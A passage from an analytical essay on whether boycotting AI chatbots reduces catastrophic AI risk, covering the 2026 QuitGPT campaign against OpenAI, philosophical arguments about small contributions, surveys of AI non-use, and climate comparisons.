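That ratio won't hold exactly, and no investor will notice one lost subscriber. But the ratio suggests that counting only the fee could understate the effect of a large boycott, especially one that made investors doubt the company's growth.

People can also refuse to invest. Anthropic's share offering is open to the public in several countries and could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* cites press reports that investors had asked for more shares than were on offer. Someone else would therefore have bought any shares one household turned down, a diversion of 1. Refusing to buy existing shares from another investor has even less effect, because the company receives no money directly from those sales.

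Consumers would also struggle to avoid the companies that invest in AI developers. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A person who switches from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to Google's Gemini still gives money to one of Anthropic's shareholders. Google can also fund AI research from its advertising revenue, so a strict boycott would have to include its search engine and email.

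### Whether small contributions count

Philosophers have argued about tiny contributions to large harms for decades, mostly using climate change and meat as examples. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a petrol-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon, purely for fun. Global warming will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive alone would not cause it. He finds no convincing moral principle that would forbid the drive. He thinks governments have an obligation to deal with climate change, and citizens should press them to do it.

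The same reasoning would let someone keep their ChatGPT subscription while campaigning for a law against the most dangerous models, which is close to what AI campaigns ask of their supporters. However, Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about what an individual is obliged to do, and it doesn't show that the drive has no effect. Warming rises with every tonne emitted, which suggests that the drive has a very small effect.

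Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) considers cases where most individual choices have no effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and reorders only when a crate has sold out. Most customers who skip a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 stops an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know where they are in the sequence has a one in 25 chance of sparing 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken spared. Kagan concludes that consumers can have a reason to abstain even when they will probably make no difference.

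AI spending also comes in large lumps. A developer might, for example, build another $1 billion data centre for every $2 billion of extra annual revenue, which is about 8.3 million subscriptions at $240 a year. One cancellation would then have about a one in 8.3 million chance of stopping a data centre, which reduces expected spending by $120. The expected reduction would be the same if the company cut its frontier spending by half of each lost fee, even though almost every cancellation has no effect.

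Mark Budolfson replies in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that real supply chains, unlike Kagan's butcher, contain waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand before the producer notices them. A customer may also have good reason to think that sales are far from a threshold. The chance of changing the producer's decision can then be much smaller than one in 25, or one in 8.3 million, and the expected effect falls well below the average.

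AI companies have a lot of this kind of slack. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, a far larger shortfall than one household could cause. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover the lost revenue from many cancelled subscriptions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use.

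A defender of Kagan can answer that slack only moves the thresholds. If a company tolerates a shortfall for three years and then cancels a data centre, some customer's departure still triggered the cancellation, and nobody knew in advance whose it would be. This answer works if the company's plans eventually follow its revenue from households, but not if they mostly depend on the supply of chips, rivals' plans or the mood of investors. Budolfson's objection is stronger for AI subscriptions than for petrol, because burning a tank of petrol causes emissions without first having to influence anyone's investment plans.

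Even a small probability matters when the possible harm is this large. Suppose AI has a one in eight chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to a billion expected deaths, and that the world has spent $2 trillion developing it. If the harm were proportional to the money, every $2,000 would account for one expected death, and a subscriber paying $20 a month would reach that amount in a little over eight years. If four fifths of the money would have gone to similar companies anyway, it would take about 40 years. If these assumptions are right, even that is far too much harm to accept for the use of a chatbot.

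Critics of this calculation dispute that risk falls in proportion to funding. A company that loses one source of money can usually find another on slightly worse terms, so losing a billionth of its funding reduces the risk by less than a billionth. Supporters reply that customers and investors copy one another, so one person's withdrawal may encourage others. Either side could be right, depending on how the company raises money at the time.

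Some supporters of non-use argue more cautiously that if AI development as a whole does more harm than good, anyone who knows only that an action helps it along should presume that the action is harmful. That is sensible for someone who knows nothing else, but people usually know more. For example, hugs always spread some disease, but hugging a friend is fine in an ordinary year and a bad idea during a deadly pandemic. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot to write to their senator about AI risk knows the purpose of their use, which the average does not take into account.

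### Gary Marcus's case for a boycott

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called for a public boycott in September. He argues that frontier developers admit to doing something dangerous, have no serious plan for making it safe and never asked the public for consent. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

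Marcus thinks humans are too widely spread, varied and resilient for machines to wipe them out. He worries instead about lesser catastrophes, such as pathogens designed with AI, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. In his view, the machines are dangerous because they are unreliable and companies have given them too much access to the internet.

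How a customer's refusal could reduce risk depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from future superintelligent models, a subscription matters only through the money and data it provides. If it comes from unreliable systems already in use, refusing also reduces the hazard directly, because one less system is acting on somebody's behalf. This direct effect is most plausible for agents, AI programs that can take actions online, and much less plausible for a family that asks a chatbot for recipes.

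Marcus proposed a boycott after politics disappointed him. He was optimistic when he testified to the US Senate three and a half years earlier, but he says nothing substantial has come to a vote since. He calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort". His path is the reverse of the politics claim, in which people turn to politics because they have nothing to do at home. However, he is only one person, and hardly a typical member of the public.

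He also says people can lift the boycott if the developers reform, which gives companies a reason to change. An individual who quietly gives up AI for good offers them no such reason, because nothing they do will bring that customer back.

Marcus expects people to object that China would carry on regardless, and he answers that it is time to make a deal with China. A deal would resolve the objection, but only governments can make one, and he has lost faith in his own. Without a deal, customers who switched from American products to Chinese ones would move revenue abroad, and a Chinese developer with its own funding could continue even if nobody switched. A large boycott might push Washington to negotiate. Its main effect would then be political, and the lost subscriptions would matter mostly because they showed how many people cared.

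In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), the programmer Alice Cecile accepts that AI could do terrible harm but thinks boycotts won't work. She describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all abstained but each person has reasons not to. She is surely right that people can't boycott AI out of existence, but a boycott that made AI development slightly slower or more careful would still reduce the risk, and Cecile grants that such efforts might help.

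### How many people would join

*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a forum post from ChatGPT's early days, makes the fullest comparison with diet. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Its author, who lives in Germany, recalls people saying that there were too few vegans to affect the market. The number of vegans in Germany then doubled between 2016 and 2020, and the market for plant-based products almost doubled between 2018 and 2020. The author suggests that people worried about AI could start the same way, and that those who can't give it up could at least use it less, like people who eat meat only occasionally.

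The German figures show that a small practice can grow, but AI abstainers may not follow the same path. A vegan can replace a beef burger with a plant-based one from a different industry, whereas the obvious replacement for a chatbot is another chatbot. Some people will happily go back to search engines, books or colleagues, but that would be expensive for companies that have reorganised their work around AI.

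One commenter under the post guesses that between 1% and 10% of a population would stick to a boycott. If 10% of OpenAI's 100 million paying customers left, each paying $20 a month, the company would lose $2.4 billion a year, nearly 5% of its revenue. At 1%, it would lose $240 million. If 80% of the lost revenue went to other AI companies (a diversion of 0.8), the industry would lose only a fifth of these sums. Even OpenAI's $2.4 billion loss would be $600 million a quarter, less than a fifth of the revenue it added in the third quarter of 2026.

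A 5% loss would still get the attention of managers and investors, especially if sales had stopped growing. But 10 million people would have to cancel, and the commenter's guess isn't based on a survey or experiment.

### Publicity, integrity and the cost of abstaining

Many supporters of a boycott hope it will make other people pay attention, and don't expect the lost fee to matter much. A friend who asks why someone won't use ChatGPT gives them a chance to talk about AI risk, and a visible campaign can embarrass a company. *Why not just boycott LLMs?* gives the example of artists who posted images protesting against AI art on ArtStation, a website for showing art. The site took the images down, which brought it more bad publicity.

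A commenter under the post says ArtStation later stopped removing the images, began requiring labels on AI-generated work in its marketplace and let artists mark their own work as off limits for training. The protest may have contributed to these changes. But the artists supplied the pictures the site depends on, and they protested in public. A company can't tell from a silent cancellation whether the customer fears extinction or thought the price was too high. Cancelling brings publicity only if the customer tells people, and a small boycott may mainly show how few have joined.

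Supporters also hope that refusal will stigmatize the AI industry. They argue that an unpopular and unprofitable industry is easier to regulate, so people who warn about AI shouldn't make it look attractive. They find it strange when prominent people who fear AI promote contests for AI-written fiction. They compare this to a climate activist holding a contest for the best steak grilled over coal, which would add very little to global emissions but would make the activist hard to take seriously.

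The usual reply is that cancelling a few subscriptions or contests hardly affects the standing of such a large industry. Low profits may not help much with regulation either. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter when Marcus complained that the Senate had voted on nothing substantial. The point about prominent people is stronger, since their behaviour is public and easy for them to change.

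Other people abstain as a matter of integrity. They don't want to pay for something they believe could kill everyone, just as many animal rights activists don't eat meat. *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*, an essay in Persuasion, also describes a personal boycott, but for a different reason. Its author wants to keep control over their own thinking and says the question isn't really whether AI will destroy the world. They admit that the boycott is getting harder to maintain and that they use AI tools to check whether they have cancer.

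A person can have good reasons of this kind even if E is zero. But those reasons don't mean the action reduces catastrophic risk, unless it also makes the person more convincing to others. It could make them less convincing if listeners decide the person is an eccentric who dislikes technology.

But abstainers give up a useful tool. Someone who earns more with AI's help could donate the difference to safety research or use the time they save to campaign. In the example with two similar companies, a $240 subscription adds only $24 to total frontier spending. A subscriber would therefore reduce risk on balance by giving more than $24 a year to work that lowers risk as much per dollar as frontier spending raises it. Few people know whether any charity meets that standard, and most subscribers will never make the donation. *Why not just boycott LLMs?* warns that motivated reasoning may lead people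 to say they need the latest AI tools for their important work when they mostly find them exciting or convenient.

Refusing to use AI can also reduce a person's influence. One commenter on the post predicts that boycotters will become "irrelevant Luddites" whose concerns are ignored, as happened to people who left social media for good reasons. Another points out that being vegan rules out very few well-paid jobs, whereas refusing AI could make someone worse at many of them. People who never use AI may also find it harder to follow what it can do, which matters if they want to advise a politician about it.

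The post's author replies that people can use AI sparingly and keep up by reading about it. That seems reasonable for a campaigner or a worried parent, but much less so for a programmer whose colleagues all use AI. Someone who only wants to know what the systems can do could also stay on the free version, which may cost the company more than it earns from that user.

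## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In January 2026, a group of American activists began asking people to give up ChatGPT. Their campaign, QuitGPT, claimed more than four million supporters by April. The campaign provides some evidence on whether people will drop an AI product when asked, although its organisers were mostly worried about Donald Trump and hardly at all about human extinction.

### From a donation to the Pentagon

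The campaign was a response to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. When the organisers told friends about the donations, the friends said they would just switch to another chatbot, according to *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organisers on the website of Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. The organisers then tried Instagram, where their first post got 20 million views.

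They also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, screened job applicants with a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The historian Rutger Bregman, who became the boycott's best-known advocate, notes in *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) that ICE had been involved in the killing of two people in Minneapolis that January.

By mid-February, Futurism was reporting that the campaign had 700,000 supporters. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Talks broke down on 27 February, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the military. A few days after the deal, the campaign claimed 1.5 million people (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and soon afterwards 2.5 million (KTVU, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon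 deal*, 2026).

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* counted about three dozen people at a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. The protest was hastily organised and held on a Tuesday, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many supporters would protest if they had the chance. But it does show that a click can reflect much less commitment than a day at a protest.

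On 22 April, The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) reported over four million signatures. The campaign was still claiming four million on 10 June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, so its growth had probably stalled. That week the campaign issued a statement attacking OpenAI's reported plans to go public. In August, *Dünya genelinde yapay zeka devlerine boykot hareketleri başladı*, in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, described users gathering around QuitGPT to protest against both ChatGPT and Claude over military use and copyright.

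### The campaign's reasons

In unofficial copies of its website from 3 and 17 February, the QuitGPT campaign accuses OpenAI of funding Trump, triggering psychosis in some users, making others emotionally dependent, adding advertisements, damaging the environment and betraying its nonprofit mission. It also mentions employees who left because of their leaders' "recklessness". It does not give catastrophic AI risk as a reason for the boycott, or mention extinction or loss of human control, in either copy.

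The Pentagon deal brought the campaign a little closer to AI risk. Farrant quotes a later statement that OpenAI was "putting us all at risk of lethal AI" for profit. Autonomous weapons could kill a great many people, but the complaint was about what a government might do with AI. Someone could agree with it without believing that advanced AI might escape human control.

Some supporters did hold that belief. David Krueger, a computer science professor who spoke at the March protest, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". Platformer found other protesters worried about surveillance, billionaires, jobs and data centres, and most of those it interviewed used AI regularly. The organisers told Psst.org that they are "not an anti-AI movement".

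OpenAI could meet all of QuitGPT's demands and still train the same models on the same schedule. In February, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and a political fund backed by the tech industry. The organisers later added that OpenAI must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

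One of the demands could still reduce catastrophic risk. According to the campaign, the industry fund spends its money attacking politicians who want to regulate AI. If OpenAI's executives stopped funding it, a law on frontier models might have a better chance of passing. That benefit would depend on OpenAI giving in to the demand rather than on the lost subscriptions.

### What the totals count

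The campaign's total rose from 17,000 to 2.5 million within weeks, but the two numbers measure different things. The 17,000 had signed pledges that they had cancelled ChatGPT or would do so. By 17 February, the website was counting people who had "taken action", which, according to a footnote, included sharing the campaign on social media. The later total could therefore include people who kept using ChatGPT.

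| Time in 2026 | Claimed total | What it included | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges from people who had cancelled or would cancel | TechRadar |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Supporters, including people who only shared posts | Futurism, QuitGPT |
| Start of March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shares and sign-ups | Farrant |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shares | KTVU |
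| April | Over 4 million | Described as petition signatures | The New Arab |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

The organisers told Psst.org that they estimated they had directly caused more than 200,000 people to cancel paid subscriptions, or about one in 22 of the four and a half million who had joined. Psst.org had not verified either number, and the organisers didn't explain how they knew which cancellations they had caused.

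Press reports often blur this difference. The introduction to the Psst.org interview says the campaign got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, but the interviewees contradict this. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* attributes to the campaign's website a figure of 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions, more than seven times the organisers' later estimate. That figure equals the total for all kinds of action a few days earlier, so somebody may have mixed the two up.

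### The jump in uninstalls

App data give a more independent picture. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), Kara Lee of Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimates that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. This became the most quoted number of the episode. It is a day-to-day change and doesn't mean that a large share of users left. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means about four in a thousand do.

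The rise in uninstalls lasted at least a few days. Between 28 February and 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday 28 February. The organisers told Psst.org that uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, about twice Lee's figure for the first day, but did not say where the number came from.

The number of people using the app changed much less. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%. Website visits fell by 17% over the same period. Lee uses Monday 23 February as the reference date for both comparisons, and people who use ChatGPT for work probably use it less at weekends, so some of the decline may be unrelated to politics. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose by 3% on the Monday after the deal.

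Lee's figures end on 3 March. They don't measure how many people reinstalled the app a month later, or how many deleted it from their phone but kept a paid account on their laptop.

The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from that of the news it was publicising. By late February, QuitGPT had been running for weeks and already claimed hundreds of thousands of supporters. Yet American downloads of ChatGPT grew by an average of 2% a day in the 30 days to 27 February, then fell by 13% on the day OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal. This timing suggests that news of the deal caused most of the fall. The campaign may still have turned some of the anger over the deal into cancellations by telling people how to act on it. A QuitGPT spokesperson conceded to The New Arab that it was "not possible to say exactly" whether the movement had played a part in the uninstalls.

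This is a single case with no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have left if they had heard the news without the campaign. It is evidence that a boycott of an AI company can attract a lot of attention and that at least some people will switch, but not of how many would switch over extinction risk, which the campaign didn't raise.

### ChatGPT's earlier losses

Bregman and the campaign both point out that ChatGPT's market share was collapsing. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from Apptopia, another app tracker, which show ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use falling from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. The boycott can't have caused this fall, because almost all of it happened before the boycott began.

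Google's Gemini gained 10.5 percentage points over the year and Elon Musk's Grok gained 13.6. Together, these gains slightly exceed the 23.8 points that ChatGPT lost. QuitGPT tells people on its website not to use Grok and adds that "hardly anyone" does, but Apptopia put Grok's share at 15.2%. Many people who left ChatGPT before the boycott, or never joined it, apparently didn't mind Musk's politics.

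ChatGPT's share could also fall while its number of users grew, because the market was expanding. Nolan reports that one in five AI users now has more than one app, so some of those who added Gemini kept ChatGPT.

Bregman uses the decline more reasonably, as evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable. A company already losing customers to rivals may take a boycott more seriously than one without rivals.

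### The cost to OpenAI

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), Alberto Romero estimates what OpenAI would lose if 10 million people quit, a number he chose to be higher than any plausible count at the time. If 5% of them were paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth $10 million a month or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. Romero gives 0.33%, which would be right for ten months of lost fees, from March to December, but he doesn't say that this is what he meant.

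The organisers' own estimate of 200,000 cancellations implies an even smaller loss. At the same price, those cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of its annualized revenue at the end of February. The organisers also claim to have reduced the company's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI's shares weren't on a public exchange, so there was no public share price to check this against. The $1.5 billion is about 31 times the lost fees, and the organisers probably got it by multiplying those fees by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue.

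Romero also considers a tipping point, citing a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which small groups abandoned an agreed convention once about a quarter of their members pushed for a new one. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people. Romero admits that the experiment was about social norms, not products, which people can drop without anyone else's agreement. A company may also change its behaviour long before a quarter of its customers have left.

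OpenAI has grown a lot since the boycott. Platformer reported annualized revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion at the end of February 2026. By the end of November it was about $50 billion. Weekly users rose from about 900 million in early March to nearly 1.2 billion in the autumn. Paying customers doubled from Romero's estimate of roughly 50 million in March to about 100 million, though the two counts may cover different products.

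These figures differ in reliability. The autumn figures for users and paying customers come from what OpenAI told investors, as reported by PYMNTS, and the revenue figures come from the press. OpenAI's public account, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, describes growth in the first quarter but gives no total for users. Messages increased in every age group, and people over 35 made up a larger share than before. This is consistent with a boycott among young people, whom QuitGPT was trying hardest to reach, but also with older people simply starting to use ChatGPT later.

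OpenAI might have grown slightly faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to stop it from doubling its annualized revenue in nine months. More than half of its revenue now comes from businesses, which the campaign had much more trouble reaching. But one supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year, according to the organisers. It would take more than 4,000 individual subscriptions to bring in that much.

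The hope of pushing OpenAI "over the edge", as QuitGPT put it, looks even weaker in hindsight. Bregman thought the company was vulnerable because it was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026. But it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, and investors were still willing to value it at $1.25 trillion. Investors seem to tolerate losses hundreds of times larger than any the boycott caused.

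### Customers who moved to Claude

Many of those who left ChatGPT switched to another frontier developer. The QuitGPT campaign helped them by recommending Claude and Gemini on its website, alongside smaller services such as Confer and Lumo. Bregman told readers that the alternatives were as good or better.

Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart on 28 February, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Downloads exaggerate the shift to Claude, since most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily American users grew by about 27% over three days. If the ratio between the two audiences was similar in the United States, the increase equalled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's American audience.

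Claude was also rising on the chart before the dispute peaked, from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. Anthropic had recently added a feature that let people import what another chatbot had stored about them, which made switching easier whatever their politics.

A customer who switched to Claude was a success for QuitGPT, because the campaign wanted to punish OpenAI for particular donations and contracts. Even by those standards, OpenAI's rivals were a compromise. Platformer points out that Google still had a Pentagon contract and that Anthropic had recently entered a military contest for swarms of autonomous drones.

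For someone worried about catastrophic AI risk, the switch achieves much less. Anthropic and Google also train frontier models, so any benefit depends mostly on whether the new company is safer than the old one. Some people believe Anthropic is safer and could reasonably see the switch as an improvement, but it doesn't reduce demand for frontier AI.

### Whether narrow, easy boycotts succeed

OpenAI responded to the public anger in March. Platformer reported that the company had tried to reassure people about the Pentagon contract, failed, and gone back to ask for more safeguards. According to the organisers, Sam Altman told employees that he had handled the deal badly. They credit pressure from both the public and employees for the response. Both were strong that week, and OpenAI also faced an embarrassing comparison with Anthropic. The organisers were still demanding an end to the political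 donations when they spoke to Psst.org.

This pattern fits research on earlier boycotts, which concerns ordinary companies rather than AI developers. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation were already declining. King has since said that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

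If King is right, QuitGPT's practice of counting social media shares is more reasonable than it seems, because shares help spread a story OpenAI would rather people forgot, even if they don't cancel any subscriptions. But OpenAI only partly fits his description of a vulnerable target, since its revenue was rising quickly while its reputation suffered and it lost market share.

Bregman argues instead that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy, with one clear target and good alternatives. He contrasts three successful examples with the calls to quit Facebook and Amazon, which he thinks failed because they asked too much of people.

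Bregman's first example is the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which began in 1955. It was narrow but far from easy. By his own account, Black residents walked or shared cars for 381 days. The boycott ended only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregation on the city's buses, so a lawsuit achieved much of what he credits to the boycott.

The Nestlé boycott of 1977, over the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, is a slightly closer comparison. The demand was narrow, but supporters had to avoid a long list of products. The boycott lasted nearly seven years, until Nestlé agreed to follow international marketing rules. Campaigners resumed it in 1988 because they thought Nestlé had broken its promise.

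His strongest example is Bud Light. Conservatives boycotted the beer in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, and people could join in just by buying another brand. Sales fell by roughly a quarter and stayed low for many months.

The three successes can't establish the rule by themselves, however, because some narrow, easy boycotts have failed. The 2020 boycott of Goya, an American food company, is similar to QuitGPT. People called for it after Goya's chief executive praised Trump, and other brands of beans were easy to find. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, though the increase disappeared within three weeks. When it's easy to switch brands, more people can join a boycott, but their opponents can also easily switch to the boycotted brand.

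Bregman's advice has a further problem for people who want to slow AI down. ChatGPT is easy to boycott because Claude and Gemini are so similar to it. The better the alternatives, the more people will join and the more of their money will go to other frontier developers. Bud Light drinkers who switched to another beer didn't have this problem, because they had no objection to brewing itself.

### The French appeal

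Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) reports that by early July 2026, nearly 150 artists, intellectuals, lawyers and politicians in France had called for a much broader boycott, covering all generative AI. The signatories included Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the comic book artist Enki Bilal. A supporter who followed their advice would give up chatbots altogether instead of switching to a rival.

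Among their reasons, Clubic mentions the use of artists' work without consent, environmental damage and insecure creative jobs. Ground News' *IA Generative*, summarising a report in the newspaper Sud Ouest, adds a threat to people's cognitive abilities. Again, the reasons did not include catastrophic risk.

This boycott is neither narrow nor easy by Bregman's standards. Matthieu Legouge, writing in Clubic, sympathises with the signatories but doubts that individual refusal can do much. People can avoid opening ChatGPT, he says, but AI is now part of search engines, office software, customer service, phones and televisions. The public is also only part of the market, and someone who has given up chatbots at home may still have to use one at work.

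## Surveys of concern, AI non-use and the sense of being able to act

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, but there is little evidence on how many of them avoid chatbots in protest. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that 51% of them never use one. The share is highest among people aged 65 and over, at 77%, compared with 34% among those under 30.

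Gottfried and colleagues asked the non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use chatbots for 29% and other people's disapproval for 3%.

The list of reasons didn't include the environment, the conduct of AI companies or the danger of more advanced AI. Someone who avoids ChatGPT because they fear human extinction would have had to choose a different reason or none, so the survey can't show how common such people are. It also ended four days before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, so it missed anyone who quit because of it.

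AI companies lose little existing business from most of this non-use. A retired person who was never interested in chatbots has no subscription to cancel. Non-users are also unlikely to become customers soon, since 67% of them said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

Some of those who told Pew they weren't interested may have stronger feelings. In *Taking no seriously*, Kaye (2026) describes a survey of 100 American non-users by the AI company Inflection AI, which found "somewhat undirected frustration" with AI as a whole. These people neither much liked nor much trusted the companies building it. The sample is very small, but an AI company has little reason to exaggerate how much people dislike its industry.

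### Reasons people give in their own words

Open-ended questions are better for finding unusual motives. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write code, nearly all at American universities, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. They asked those who had never tried AI programming tools, or had stopped using them, to explain why, and 210 did.

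Ethical concerns and the wish to learn to program without help each appeared in 45 of the answers (21%). Having no need for the tools came up in 42 answers, wasted time in 41 and inaccuracy in 40. Of the answers that raised ethical concerns, 25 mentioned the environment, 24 mentioned the practices of AI companies, such as training on other people's work without permission, and some mentioned both.

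O'Brien and colleagues list no category for extinction or loss of human control. If one in 50 of these non-users had given either as a reason for avoiding AI, that would have been about four of the 210 answers. The researchers could have filed a few such answers under company practices, so the lack of a category doesn't prove that there were none. The scientists were also volunteers recruited through mailing lists, and they were explaining only why they didn't use AI for programming.

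Artists refuse AI more often, and for reasons closer to their own work. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. Some had tried it and found the results unusable. One gave up image generators after learning that the companies had taken art without the artists' permission.

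These percentages probably overstate opposition among artists in general. Most participants came through the social network of the first author, an illustrator, and the invitation said the study was about AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views.

Not using AI can also help an artist's career. One illustrator told the researchers that art directors in serious fields blacklist anyone they catch using AI, and another said many clients chose them partly for not using it. For these artists, acting on principle also serves their self-interest, which is rarely true for programmers or office workers.

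*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of people refusing to use AI as a matter of conscience. It is based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States in the spring of 2024. Eight never used generative AI. Several described training on artists' work without consent as theft, and some stayed away out of solidarity with artists who were losing jobs. One felt guilty about having once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. Another had stopped putting their art online so that nobody could train a model on it, which withholds training data that AI companies need, as well as a customer's money.

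The people in these studies who refused AI on principle mostly objected to harms they believed were already happening, such as copying, lost commissions and pollution. The researchers do not report catastrophic risk as a reason. Some people do give up AI because they fear extinction, and some of them argue online for doing so, but they seem to be a small part of a large group of non-users who are mostly uninterested in AI.

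### Giving up AI for the sake of the climate

A scientist who avoids ChatGPT because of the electricity it uses is taking a household action against climate change rather than AI risk. Some people, then, already see chatbots, like meat and flights, as something to limit for the sake of the climate.

Andy Masley, a blogger, thinks avoiding chatbots should rank low among personal climate actions. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, he estimates that 100 chatbot prompts cause 28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including those from training the model and making the hardware. A one-minute hot shower causes more. At that rate, giving up 100 prompts a day would save about 10 kilograms a year. This is twice the saving Wynes and Nicholas found for reusable shopping bags, but about a twentieth of the saving from recycling and little more than a hundredth of the saving from a year without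 meat.

Masley also says that 100 prompts add about 0.007% to a person's daily emissions, but his own estimate of 28 grams of carbon dioxide for those prompts is roughly 0.06% of the 44 kilograms or so that an average American emits a day. The corrected figure is still tiny, so the mistake doesn't damage his argument.

Small savings add up when millions of people make them, but Masley argues that everything else people do adds up too. If an activity causes a ten-thousandth of each person's emissions, it also causes about a ten-thousandth of the world's, however many people there are. He estimates that all AI, including many systems other than chatbots, produced about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The world total was 41,600 million tonnes, so AI's share was about 0.07%.

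He also has the more practical worry that most people will change only a few habits for the climate, so a request to give up chatbots may displace a more useful one. To show how much more useful political work can be, he imagines 500 people who spend a year keeping a nuclear power plant open for another decade. Each person's share of the saving is 70,000 tonnes, as much as 175,000 people save by going vegan for a year. The example assumes that the campaign succeeds and that the plant would have closed without it, but even with a one in a thousand chance of success, each campaigner's expected saving would be 70 tonnes.

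Masley's figures cover text prompts in 2024. Generating a video, or running an AI agent for several hours, probably uses far more electricity than a short text answer. People who boycott AI for the climate may also care less about their own prompts than about how many data centres the industry will build. But a customer's refusal to use AI would reduce those emissions only if it changed a company's investment plans, which is also the doubtful step in a boycott over catastrophic risk.

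A chatbot subscription adds very little to a household's carbon footprint, but it may be the only money the household pays directly to a frontier developer. If giving it up does any good, it is probably more likely to help with AI risk than with the climate. Yet among the scientists, at least, the climate was the common motive for not using AI, and AI risk was not among the motives reported.

### Employers and the choice not to use AI

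Work makes non-use harder because some employers expect their staff to use AI. In the February survey, Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 75% of employees said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 44% daily.

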